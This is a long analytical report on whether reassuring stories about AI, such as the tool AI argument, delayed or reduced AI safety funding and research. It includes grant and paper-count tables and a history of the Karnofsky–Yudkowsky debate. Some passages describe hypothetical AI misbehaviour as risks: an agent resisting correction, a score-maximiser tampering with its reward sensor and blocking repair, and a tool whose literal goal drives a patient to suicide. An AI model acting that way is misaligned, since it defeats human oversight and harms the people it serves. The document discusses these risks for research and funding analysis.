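# How reassuring stories about AI have shaped funding and attention for safety research

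## What are the reassuring stories, and what would count as displacement?

AI safety research is technical work to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence. Much of it concerns alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Other parts include interpretability, which examines a model's internals to explain its outputs, and evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it tends to behave. One of the first organisations in the field, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), opened in 2000. It first tried to speed up the arrival of advanced AI and turned to its dangers only in 2005, as Campos and Schiff recount in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*.

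Over the same quarter-century, engineers, executives, philanthropists and scholars have offered reasons to think that advanced AI needs little special safety work. They have said that it will be a tool, that it is far away, that a person will stay in charge, that people will merge with it, or that it is only autocomplete. A reassuring story is a claim about AI that makes dedicated safety research look less necessary or urgent to anyone who believes it. Such a claim can be true, and some of these may be. The historical question is whether the people who believed these stories put less money or fewer working years into safety than they otherwise would have, and whether that was a mistake.

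### The worry and the five replies

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the standard worry in steps. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want. King Midas, for example, got what he asked for and could no longer eat. People may therefore give a badly specified goal to an agent, meaning an AI system that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal. Staying switched on and gathering resources help with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals would try to do both. Philosophers call this argument instrumental convergence. The agent might then resist people who noticed the mistake and tried to correct it, and if it was far more capable than they were, they would probably lose.

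Holden Karnofsky (2016) gives a more mundane version in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. At the time, he led Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. A program that learns Atari games by maximising its score plays very well. A much more capable program of the same kind, operating outside the game, could maximise its score by tampering with the sensor that reports it and preventing anyone from repairing the sensor. It would look safe in every test until it was capable enough to find that strategy.

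Each reassuring story breaks this argument at a different place. In a form that their defenders would accept, they run:

- Tool AI: an advanced system can answer questions or suggest plans and leave the acting to people. Karnofsky, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), compared it to Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one but has no aim of its own and so no reason to trick the driver.
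- Far away: AI that could cause a catastrophe lies many decades off, and it will probably rest on methods so unlike today's that safety work done now would turn out to be irrelevant.
- Human in the loop: a person will review or approve what the system does, and people can always step in or switch it off. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, put it as a question in 2016, which Swoboda and colleagues quote: "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?"
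- Merger: people will join with AI, for example through brain implants, so there will be no separate machine intelligence to leave them behind or overrule them. The inventor Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* is the best-known statement; *Timeline of AI safety* dates it to 2005 and contrasts its optimism with the alarm of the computer scientist Bill Joy.
- Autocomplete: a language model only predicts the next word of a text. It wants nothing and plans nothing, so the dangers that people attribute to advanced AI do not apply to it.

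These stories don't form a single outlook. For example, expecting to merge with a superhuman machine in 2045 contradicts the belief that such machines are centuries away. People who tell one of the stories also don't necessarily oppose safety work. In the post with the Google Maps comparison, Karnofsky called the reduction of existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad) a fairly promising area for philanthropy. He had separate objections to the Singularity Institute as an organisation, and by 2016, when he wrote *Three key issues I've changed my mind about*, his views on AI risk itself had changed considerably.

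### From a story to a smaller field

For a reassuring story to shrink a research field or slow its growth, five things have to happen in order, and showing that each one happened takes its own kind of evidence.

1. Someone tells the story where people with money or research time will meet it. Speeches, articles and blog posts are enough to establish this, and counts across large bodies of text show how common the story was.
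2. Some of those people believe it. Surveys measure belief, and experiments can show that a text changed it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, gave each participant one of four passages at random. One was by the computer scientist Stuart Russell on alignment; another, the baseline, was a magazine article about AI misuse that left existential risk out.
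3. The belief changes how they rank problems. The best evidence is a dated document in which a funder or researcher gives reasons, ideally one from before the change and one from after. Interviews help, with the usual allowance for memory.
4. They move money or time as a result. Grant databases, budgets and career histories record this.
5. The field ends up with less safety work than it would otherwise have had. Counts of papers and researchers supply one half of that comparison. The other half has to come from a stand-in, such as similar funders who never believed the story.

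A reassuring story can either lower or raise AI safety in a funder's ranking. Open Philanthropy ranked causes by importance, neglectedness (how little others were doing) and tractability (whether extra effort would achieve anything). The claim that advanced AI is far away bears mostly on tractability, which Karnofsky wrote in 2016 had long been his biggest reservation, because work on so distant a technology "could easily be futile". But if a story persuades everybody else, the cause becomes more neglected, and therefore more attractive to the one funder who remains unpersuaded. That funder can then replace part of the support the story drove away.

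### Displacement, with invented numbers

Displacement is the safety money or work that would have existed without the reassuring story, minus what did exist. There are records only of what did exist, so displacement has to be estimated.

Suppose a safety field received $4 million last year, and a hundred other donors could each have given it $100,000, for an apparent shortfall of $10 million. Eighty of them had heard that advanced AI was a century away, and forty believed it. Thirty of those forty had already settled on malaria or climate change and would have stayed with those causes whatever they thought about AI. The story changed the priorities of the other ten, but four of them would never have followed through on a gift, so it led six donors to withhold a total of $600,000. One wealthy supporter saw the gap and gave $200,000 that she would otherwise have kept, which is already included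 in the $4 million. Without the story, the field would have received $4.4 million, so displacement is $400,000, or one twenty-fifth of the apparent shortfall.

Now vary the hidden facts and leave the accounts alone.

| What is true behind the accounts | Recorded funding | Funding without the story | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $4.0m | $4.4m | $0.4m |
| All forty believers would otherwise have given | $4.0m | $7.8m | $3.8m |
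| As above, but the story's calmer tone also brought in five donors whom talk of doom had put off | $4.0m | $3.9m | −$0.1m |

An auditor would find $4 million in every row, so low spending alone does not show whether a reassuring story displaced safety research, even when spending is very low and the stakes are very high. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which more than a hundred contributors from 13 countries helped to write, warns that investment in AI capabilities continues to outpace safety efforts. That could be true whether reassuring stories displaced a lot of safety research, displaced none, or helped it.

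Funding can also fall without reducing research. If the field's institutes had nobody to hire, the missing $400,000 would have sat in a bank, and no research would have been displaced. A gift that arrives three years late appears in the fourth year's total instead of the first's, but the delay may set research back more than the sum suggests, because early money pays to train people who later train others. Karnofsky thought this slow building of fields was among the things philanthropy does best.

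A count of safety work has to state what it includes before anyone can say how a reassuring story affected it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that the field includes any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI systems, including work on bias, privacy and misinformation. They also show that many people in the field use a much narrower definition, centred on catastrophes from future systems. If a donor hears that advanced AI is far away and moves a grant from alignment to algorithmic bias, the story has displaced the whole grant under the narrow definition but nothing under the broad one. Some stories also come with their own research programme. The *Singapore Consensus* lists the use of non-agentic AI systems as guardrails for agents among its research directions, which is closely related to tool AI, and a funder persuaded by the tool AI story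 might fund that work.

### Other reasons for a small field

Even a well-documented causal chain has rival explanations, because several other factors kept safety research small and would have done so if nobody had told a reassuring story.

The first possibility is that the story was a fair reading of the evidence. In August 2015, GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy grew, published a review of the cause titled *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*. It reports surveys in which many AI researchers gave a substantial probability to machines that could do most human jobs within 10 to 40 years, and adds that confident forecasts were difficult or impossible. A year later Karnofsky put the chance of "transformative AI", meaning AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution, at 10% or more within 20 years, and thought that it might also be over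 a century away. A careful funder at the time could have looked at this evidence and ranked other problems higher, and would probably have done the same without the reassuring story. What AI could do by 2026 doesn't change this, because funders at the time couldn't have known about it.

No academic field was responsible for the problem, either, and when a problem has no departments or journals, hardly anyone's job includes asking for money to solve it. GiveWell found two small institutes, MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, each with a budget of about $1 million a year, and limited attention from mainstream computer science before 2015. According to Karnofsky, few people at the specialist organisations had much experience of mainstream machine learning.

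Karnofsky judged that AI and machine learning, "culturally and institutionally", gave researchers little incentive to engage with the risks. In early 2016 he and his colleagues asked 35 researchers for a conversation, seeking out sceptics in particular, and spoke to 25. They met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected, and most of the 25 had not spent much time on the question. This suggests inattention more than belief in a reassuring story, but it is not decisive. A few prominent researchers whom they suspected of deep scepticism declined to talk, and a reassuring story might be why others had given the question so little time.

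The evidence is mixed on room for more funding, meaning how much extra money a field could use well at a given time. In 2016 Karnofsky complained of a lack of "shovel-ready" grants and said that senior staff time was scarcer than money, but he also thought some existing organisations could absorb substantially more funding. Usable proposals did exist, at least once somebody had advertised for them. When the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, ran a research competition in 2015 with $10 million from Elon Musk, it received more good proposals than the budget could cover. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) describes a further $1,186,000 to pay for more of them.

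Finally, other causes competed for the money. Open Philanthropy reported raising the priority of AI in an update that also listed immigration policy, land use reform and macroeconomic policy among its next priorities. Three years later, only about 5% of its grants targeted risks from AI, according to the talk *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* (2018). A grants database doesn't show whether a donor passed over AI safety because they thought AI was safe or because they thought malaria was a worse problem.

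These explanations aren't always independent of the stories. If careers rewarded other work because senior professors believed that advanced AI was far away, then the career incentives were an effect of the story, and it would be wrong to subtract their influence from the story's. Showing this requires evidence of what the professors believed, which is harder to get than evidence of what they funded.

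### The opposite complaint

Critics of AI alarm make the same charge in reverse, that talk of extinction takes attention and resources away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation and the loss of privacy. A *Nature* editorial made this argument in 2023, and so have the AI researchers Timnit Gebru and Melanie Mitchell. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument and find it largely unsupported. Their most useful point is that the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 explains the rise in both generative AI investment and talk of existential risk, so the talk need not have caused the investment. They add that attention is not always zero-sum, and point to laws on deepfakes and other present harms that politicians passed when talk of extinction was at its loudest. They concede that some distraction is possible. Risto Uuk, one of the paper's seven co-authors, works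 at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks.

Both objections apply just as much to reassuring stories. Slow progress in AI could lead people both to say that advanced AI is far away and to fund less safety research, without the first causing the second. A donor persuaded by the tool AI argument may still give to alignment as insurance.

Researchers have tested whether alarming stories about AI distract people from present harms more directly than whether reassuring stories distract them from safety research, because they can show people an alarming text and then ask about present harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi in which existential-risk narratives raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about current harms. The experiment measured individuals' concerns, so it doesn't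 show how institutions set their agendas or divide their budgets.

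## How much money and research has safety received, and when did it grow?

AI safety had almost no grant money before 2014. Open Philanthropy then supplied most of the funding until about 2022, and governments became large funders in 2023. In 2026, the main donors expect to give more than three times what they gave in 2025. Rapid growth in published research came later. At the three leading machine-learning conferences, safety papers made up 0.3% of accepted papers in 2019, 1.5% in 2023 and 8.3% in 2026.

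Any claim that a reassuring story displaced safety work has to be consistent with these figures. But the figures are less precise than they look, and some apparent peaks come from a single gift or from how a gift was recorded.

### Grants by period

The most detailed record is a dataset of 323 dated events between 2005 and June 2026, covering new organisations, publications and gifts. The grants it lists with a stated amount, funder and year total about $764 million.

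| Period | Itemised grants | Average per year | Main sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005–2013 | almost none | – | – |
| 2014–2019 | $128m | $21m | Open Philanthropy |
| 2020–2021 | $59m | $29m | Open Philanthropy, Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| 2022–2023 | $242m | $121m | the same two, FTX, UK government |
| 2024–2025 | $335m | $168m | mostly governments |

The dataset runs into 2026 but has no payments for that year yet. Its first row is for 2014, but people may have paid for safety work before then. MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute were already running, and small donations rarely leave a public record.

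Open Philanthropy's spending on technical safety was $1.19 million in 2015, $6.56 million in 2016 and $43.2 million in 2017. Three grants account for most of this money, so the rise is limited evidence of growth across the field. Almost all of the 2015 total was a top-up for the Future of Life Institute's research competition. In 2016 the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, received $5.6 million over two years. In March 2017 OpenAI received $30 million that it could spend on any of its work. Without that grant, the 2017 total falls to about $13 million. OpenAI was building AI as well as studying its risks, so it is debatable how much of the $30 million should count as safety funding.

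In 2019 Open Philanthropy committed another $55 million, over five years, to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy institute at Georgetown University. This grant and the OpenAI grant together come to $85 million, equal to two-thirds of the itemised total for 2014–2019. Funding depended on so few decisions that one programme officer's change of mind could have altered the overall trend.

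*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, last updated in January 2025, lists older estimates for the whole field of about $9 million in 2017 and $40 million in 2019. The 2017 estimate is far below what Open Philanthropy alone awarded that year. The estimate and the award total may both be right, because a funder records a grant in full when it awards it, while the recipient spends it over several years. The 2017 estimate might also leave out OpenAI.

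Open Philanthropy's annual total peaked at $81.7 million in 2021. That figure includes $11 million for the Berkeley centre to spend over five years, so part of the peak reflects when the grant was recorded. Cryptocurrency donors also gave large sums that year. MIRI received $15.6 million from an anonymous donor and $4 million from Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum network. The Future of Life Institute received a cryptocurrency donation of $665 million, which the *Overview* leaves out of its chart. That gift equals nearly nine-tenths of the total value of the itemised grants in the 323-event dataset. If it is included, 2021 becomes the biggest year for safety funding until 2026, and funding appears to collapse after 2021.

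### The FTX collapse and the arrival of governments

The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 with money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and a pledge of about $160 million. Named grants to AI safety came to $18.7 million by August; the *Overview* estimates $32 million. FTX went bankrupt on 11 November, and recipients had to return many of the donations from the previous three months. Even the higher figure is less than half of what Open Philanthropy gave in 2021. The greater loss was probably the money organisations expected in later years, though the pledge also covered other causes and nobody knows how much would have gone to safety.

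Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on keeping AI systems under control even if they are misaligned, received $10.7 million from Open Philanthropy and $6.6 million from FTX in 2022. In 2023, Open Philanthropy gave it $5.3 million. This drop could have happened even if nobody's opinion of AI had changed.

Government money arrived in 2023. Of the $764 million, about $339 million came from eight public programmes, $415 million from philanthropists, and $9 million from a fund that AI companies set up. The government figures include announced budgets that agencies may not have spent. Britain's April 2023 promise of £100 million, about $125 million, is half of the itemised total for 2022 and 2023.

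Private giving was uneven over the same years. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money comes mostly from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gave $5.5 million in 2020, $42.3 million in 2023, $24 million in 2024 and $34.9 million in 2025.

### The rise in 2025 and 2026

Coefficient Giving increased its technical safety grants from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). The chief executive, Alexander Berger, attributes the increase to more capable models. He says they made safety experiments easier to run, so the field now lacked money and trained people more than ideas. The organisation published a call for proposals and made more than 200 grants.

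Funders surveyed in the summer of 2026 planned to give much more. The survey counted all their AI safety giving, including policy work and training. Nine of the funders have figures for both years.

| Funder | Gave in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400m | $1,000m |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $350m |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30m | $100m |
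| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $30m |
| Four smaller funders | $16m | $50m |
| Sum | $541m | $1,780m |

Most of the right-hand column is guesswork. The Longview figure is double what it appears to have directed in the first half of the year. The OpenAI Foundation's programme also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people. Some of these funders give money to one another, so the totals count a little of it twice. In March Coefficient Giving warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026, because helping to start new organisations takes up staff time, but by May it expected to give about $1 billion of its main donor's money. The estimates would still have to be too high by a factor of three for 2026 to show no growth.

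### Four counts that don't add up

The 323-event dataset keeps four kinds of money apart:

- Itemised grants: $764 million.
- Donors' annual totals, available for two funders: about $304 million from Open Philanthropy and $4 million from the smaller Long-Term Future Fund.
- Venture capital in safety companies: about $268 million in five deals.
- Pledges, organisations' budgets and estimates for the whole field, which have no meaningful sum.

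Adding the first two would count Open Philanthropy's grants twice. They also disagree, because the itemised list includes only $177 million from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's annual total for 2021 alone is larger than the itemised grants from all funders in 2020 and 2021 combined. Investors in a safety company expect a return, and much of the venture money went to firms that sell protection against attacks on AI systems. A pledge may never be paid, as the FTX case showed, and an estimate for the whole field already includes the budgets of the organisations in it.

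The grant lists also include some money twice. Britain and the United States both fund safety through research agencies, but $5 million of a $20 million programme at America's National Science Foundation came from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy also supplies about half of the Long-Term Future Fund's money.

Totals can differ even for a single funder. For Open Philanthropy's technical safety work in 2024, the public grants database gives about $28 million and Berger's letter gives $46 million. For the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the itemised list gives $144 million, while the *Overview* gives $53 million for AI safety up to 2024. The larger sum probably includes grants to other causes. Fortune (2025) reported a count by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture and a critic of "AI doom" groups, that put a few donors' spending on studying or reducing existential risk from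 AI at more than $1 billion. Her total and the $764 million could both be accurate counts of different things.

A displacement estimate therefore has to use the same data series throughout. Comparing an early year from the itemised list with a later year from donors' annual totals could show growth or a decline that never happened.

### Spending inside companies and universities

Grant lists leave out the salaries that AI companies pay their own safety researchers. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* gives the only estimate with a stated method, which is $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. It covers Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and a smaller company, Conjecture. The estimate multiplies the size of each company's safety team by the typical salary, then doubles the result to allow for office space, computing and other costs.

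All three are weak. The team sizes are guesses, with 5 to 20 people at OpenAI and 10 to 40 at Anthropic, where the calculation assumes 164 employees in total. The factor of two is a rule of thumb from the tax returns of two non-profits, where total costs were 1.6 and 3.3 times wages. The *Overview* acknowledges that AI companies probably spend far more than a non-profit on computing. The estimate also predates most of the companies' recent growth, and there is no comparable estimate for 2026. The companies could have spent about as much on safety in 2023 as Open Philanthropy did ($46 million) or several times as much, and both are equally plausible.

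The estimate for universities is even less certain. The *Overview* estimates that about $1 million a year came from sources other than the usual safety donors, but its model gives a range of $220,000 to $64 million. The low end counts only academics close to the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do the most good with their money and careers and have supplied much of the field's funding. The high end also includes other academics' work. This nearly three-hundredfold range is too wide to support any conclusion about displacement. If universities were already spending $64 million a year on relevant work, a reassuring story that kept away a few million dollars of philanthropy did much less damage than the grant lists suggest.

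### What happened to the research

Paper counts include some of the research that funding totals leave out, such as work by company and university staff. One series covers every paper accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the leading machine-learning conferences. Another counts safety papers on arXiv, a website where researchers post work before publication.

| Year | Safety's share of conference papers | Safety papers at the conferences | All papers accepted there | Safety papers on arXiv |
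|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 | – |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 | – |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 | 351 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 | 427 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 | 890 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 | 2,191 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 | 3,813 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 | – |

A language model read the title and abstract of all 55,794 papers in the conference series and sorted them into four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explanation; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. It then gave each safety paper one of 17 subjects. The boundaries between the classes are fuzzy, and an abstract can make a paper sound more or less relevant to safety than it is.

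Safety's share of papers depends more on how safety is defined than on occasional misclassifications. Under the broad definition that Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend, the fairness papers would count as safety, as would much of the work on truthfulness and reliability. A stricter definition might exclude interpretability (657 papers) and adversarial robustness (298), which is about making models resist inputs designed to fool them. That would cut the share over the whole period from 4.2% to 2.5%, and would change the early years more than the later ones because adversarial robustness was the largest subject from 2020 to 2022. Only 43 of the 2,328 safety papers are about scheming, deception or control, the subjects closest to the worry that an agent will resist correction.

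The arXiv count relies on searching titles and abstracts for phrases, and small changes to the search have large effects. Removing the bare word "interpretability" from one subject's search cut its results severalfold. Papers on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, are also hard to classify. The technique began as safety research and is now a standard way to make commercial chatbots useful. A search for it and related methods returns 25 papers from 2021 and 1,777 from 2025. The field has 3,813 papers in total, so it matters a great deal whether those 1,777 count as safety papers.

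Between 2021 and 2025, the arXiv count rose elevenfold and the number of safety papers at the conferences rose 24-fold. Part of the difference arose because the conferences accepted far more papers on every subject. Safety's share of conference papers rose ninefold. Some of the remaining growth may reflect a change of outlet, since much early safety work appeared as blog posts, reports and workshop papers, which the conference count excludes. Authors may also have become more willing to put "AI safety" in an abstract. But relabelling is unlikely to explain all of the growth, because every measure rose steeply and had its largest proportional jump between 2023 and 2024.

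Most of the new papers came from people with no identifiable link to the field's own organisations and funders. Five of the nine safety papers had such a link in 2019, compared with 150 of the 954 that could be checked in 2026, though the 150 is probably a slight undercount. Interpretability is the largest safety subject at the conferences, yet itemised grants specifically for it total only about $1 million. Reassuring stories could therefore have kept thousands of researchers away from safety, or stopped keeping them away, without much effect on the grant data.

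### Next to AI as a whole

There is no good total for spending on AI. Our World in Data's *External funding for privately held AI companies* (2026) tracks venture capital, private equity and acquisitions. It leaves out government money, companies' internal research, spending on buildings and chips, and all publicly traded companies, so it understates the total. A few very large deals can also change its figures sharply from one year to the next.

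Anthropic's base share offering in 2026 was about $81 billion, according to the Associated Press ("Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever", November 2026). That is some 45 times what the nine funders expect to give to safety in the whole year. The ratio is rough, because the offering is investment in one company and not a year's spending. It is also poor evidence of displacement, because people buy shares to make money and safety donors get none back. The gap would be enormous even if everybody agreed that advanced AI was dangerous.

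### Looking for a dip or a delay

Each story has a period in which its effect ought to be easiest to see.

| Story | Where displacement could appear | What the figures look like |
|---|---|---|
| Tool AI | 2012–2015, as a late start by the first large funder | Almost no grants before 2014; Open Philanthropy begins in 2015 |
| Far away | Before 2015 in grants; until about 2022 in papers | Both very low |
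| Human in the loop | 2016–2022, as missing government programmes | Very little government money until 2023 |
| Merger | From 2005, as wealthy technologists who never give | No record of gifts that people didn't make |
| Autocomplete | 2020–2023, as a slow response to language models | Paper share flat in 2020–2021; Open Philanthropy's total falls after 2021 |

The figures contain delays and one dip. The delay before the first large funder is the easiest to investigate, because a handful of people made the decision and wrote down their reasons. More than money was missing, though. Berger recalls that in the early years the organisation was short of both talented people and a clear idea of what to fund.

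The low share of papers up to 2022 is harder to interpret. Researchers may have held back because they believed advanced AI was far away. Thousands of machine-learning researchers already had the skills to do safety work when the share nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, and some of them could probably have started sooner. But many of the later experiments needed models that didn't exist in 2019 or that outsiders couldn't study. If that was the main obstacle, even thoroughly alarmed researchers would have produced few more of these papers. The pause in growth in 2020 and 2021 is too small to support either explanation, since the two years differ by only five papers.

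Open Philanthropy's annual totals for safety grants fell from $81.7 million in 2021 to about $46 million in 2023 and no more than about $50 million in 2024. Many people were dismissing language models as autocomplete during those years, so the timing is consistent with reassuring stories reducing funding. But the 2021 total includes grants for several years ahead, and according to Berger's letter, the technical safety team had a slow start before 2025. The number of safety papers at the conferences also rose from 31 in 2021 to 370 in 2024, which is hard to reconcile with a general loss of interest, although donors and researchers may have believed different things.

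Apart from the OpenAI Foundation, most of the growth in 2026 comes from funders who have supported safety for years. If reassuring stories had been keeping many rich people from giving, one might expect many new donors once the stories became harder to believe. The stories may never have deterred many donors, they may still be deterring them, or newly worried people may need a few years to start giving. The totals are compatible with all three explanations.

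### What a yearly total mixes together

A donor's yearly giving to safety is roughly a product of four things:

safety giving = wealth × share of wealth given away × share of giving meant for safety × share of that budget which staff manage to place

A reassuring story mainly affects the third factor, the donor's interest in safety. If a story halves that interest while the donor's fortune doubles, total funding stays the same, so the total doesn't show the story's effect. Funding also drops if the donor's fortune halves, even though their beliefs haven't changed.

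The fortunes behind this funding depend heavily on AI. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder who provides most of Coefficient's money, both have large investments tied to AI. He asks what would happen if the leading companies lost 80% of their value within two years. One commenter reported that Claude put the chance of this at 10%, and said their own guess would have been higher. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of theirs. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Berger expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. Only part of that would go to safety, and the projection depends on both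 Anthropic and OpenAI going public.

It is hard to measure how much reassuring stories affect safety funding, because rapid progress in AI makes "it is far away" and "it is only autocomplete" less convincing and also makes safety donors richer. Giving would rise at about the time the stories weakened even if no donor had ever believed them. An AI crash would make the stories more believable just as donors had less to give.

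The last factor in the product can also change independently of belief. The Counterfactual, a blog that wants most new safety money to go into media campaigns and politics, estimates that the whole field has 30 to 60 grantmakers. It argues that research could not absorb billions of dollars, because only a few thousand people work on AI risk. Staff at Coefficient say that when they fail to fill a grantmaking job, millions of dollars in grants are usually delayed by another year. Others doubt that staff time is the limit, and say that several established organisations could use more money now. A year of low grants may still reflect a hiring problem rather than a change in belief.

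In November 2022, FTX went bankrupt, which cut off a major source of money, and OpenAI released ChatGPT, which changed what millions of people thought about AI. The effects of these two events are also hard to separate in an annual series, which has only one number for 2022 and one for 2023.

The share of a funder's budget that goes to safety is a better guide to its beliefs than the total, because the total also depends on how wealthy the funder is. About 5% of Open Philanthropy's grants targeted AI risk in 2018. By early 2025, AI safety had received about 12% of all the money Open Philanthropy had ever given, and in 2025 alone the share was close to 40%. These percentages come from different counts, but the change is too large for that to explain it. We can't tell from them which belief changed, or whether the organisation had simply found more projects it wanted to fund. Technical safety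 grants more than tripled in 2025 under Berger, who writes that he was at first sceptical that AI work was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought, and that he began each of the last few years half expecting progress in AI to slow down.

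## Did the tool AI argument delay the first large funder?

The tool AI argument probably delayed the first large funder, but not by much. Holden Karnofsky published the argument in May 2012, and Open Philanthropy made its first AI safety grant in August 2015. He had several other reasons for holding back, most of which predated his interest in tool AI. The argument may account for a tenth to a quarter of the delay, which would amount to between $150,000 and $3.6 million in grants. The lower half of that range is more plausible.

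The evidence is unusually good. Karnofsky published notes of his conversations while he was still making up his mind, and in 2016 he wrote a long account of how his views had changed, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. Readers can check his recollections against the earlier notes.

### The argument

The Google Maps comparison first appears in Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), a phone transcript and emails between Karnofsky and Jaan Tallinn, who was by then a donor to the Singularity Institute. On the phone, Karnofsky asked why a computer that could work out the results of different actions couldn't just report them. Five days later he wrote that he imagined something like Google Maps. The user would state a goal, the program would return instructions and a picture of the outcome, and the user could then add constraints and ask again.

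He set out the full version a year later in his post on the institute. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a reader's repost of that part with comments, preserves the text. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A program that plans does two things. It calculates which action would score best on some measure, given a fixed set of data, and then it does something with the answer.
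2. An agent carries out the action. A tool describes the action to a person, along with its likely results and the alternatives.
3. In nearly all existing software, programmers can separate the two steps. IBM's Watson played the quiz show *Jeopardy!* as an agent, but it could just as easily have displayed its best answers with a score beside each.
4. A tool isn't trying to bring anything about, so it has no reason to deceive its user. It may misunderstand a question and rank the options badly, but it won't do so as a trick.
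5. Since almost all software can run as a tool, people should expect the same of very advanced AI.
6. Research on giving agents safe goals, the Singularity Institute's speciality, may therefore turn out to be unnecessary. It could even do harm by encouraging people to build agents.

The last step makes this a reassuring story. Karnofsky did tell Tallinn that such a tool would be "enormously dangerous" because it would help its user get whatever that user wanted, and he worried about somebody using it to take over the world. But he didn't think research on safe goals would do much about that danger.

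Karnofsky also answered three objections in advance. Some people had told him that advanced AI would come from a program rewriting its own code, and that the result would be an agent. He replied that engineers could run a tool through a fixed number of rounds of improvement and get a better tool. Others said that a tool would need to act to gather data. He replied that it could work from the data it had and recommend collecting more. The third objection was that people would build agents anyway to get ahead of their rivals. He partly accepted this, but thought that anyone so reckless would ignore safety research too, so the remedy was security measures to stop them.

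The tool argument was one of the post's three objections to the institute's ideas. Karnofsky also gave odds of over 90% that an AI with carefully designed "friendly" goals would still turn out disastrously, and over 90% that the distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would prove meaningless or unimportant. Either belief would have been enough to put off a donor.

### The replies

Tallinn had found a weakness in the tool AI argument before the post was written. Anyone could turn a tool into an agent by attaching a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queried the tool for what to do and then did it. He imagined one that kept querying the tool for which packets of data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky answered that Google Maps doesn't drive your car unless you connect it to the car, which he considered neither easy nor tempting.

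Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, replied to the post on 12 June 2012. He pointed out that AI programmers were more interested in self-driving cars than in better maps. Plenty of ordinary software also acts without the user's approval, such as the software that adjusts a car's fuel mixture.

Yudkowsky mainly criticized the step in which the tool explains its recommendation. The chess computer Deep Blue could recommend a move, but its reasons would be a tree of billions of positions. An advanced AI might recommend a DNA sequence as a cure for cancer, and no human could check that the resulting protein would fold as predicted. Telling the tool to prefer plans that people understand and predictions that come true could also fail. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a reader, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the tool reports that death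 is certain and near. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost and satisfies the tool's instructions.

He also argued that building a safe tool would take almost the same skills as building a safe agent, because somebody would still have to work out what the program was really optimising. This point matters more for funding because, if he was right, the tool argument was a reason to fund slightly different safety research, not less of it.

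Karnofsky and Yudkowsky kept arguing in the comments, and much of their disagreement depended on whether people can see why a program gives the answers it does. Karnofsky thought good interfaces usually made that possible. Yudkowsky mentioned the winning entry in Netflix's million-dollar contest to predict film ratings, which blended 107 algorithms. Karnofsky guessed that its designers had good ways of seeing why it recommended what it did, but neither man could settle the question in 2012.

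Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, later made the best-known case that tool AIs won't remain tools, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Part of the argument is economic. If human approval takes up half the time of each decision in a trading system, even an infinitely fast algorithm can only double the system's speed. As the AI gets faster, human approval accounts for a larger share of the remaining delay, so the incentive to remove the human grows.

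The other part of Branwen's argument concerns intelligence. A program learns faster if it can choose which data to study, which experiment to run next and how long to spend on each question, and these are all actions. An agent can also decline to act, in which case it does whatever a tool would do. Branwen argues that, with enough data to learn when acting helps, the best agent should therefore do at least as well as the best tool. He also disputes Karnofsky's example of Google Maps. So many drivers follow its directions that they change the traffic it predicts, which means it does more than describe the roads. Branwen concedes that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow the shift from tools to agents.

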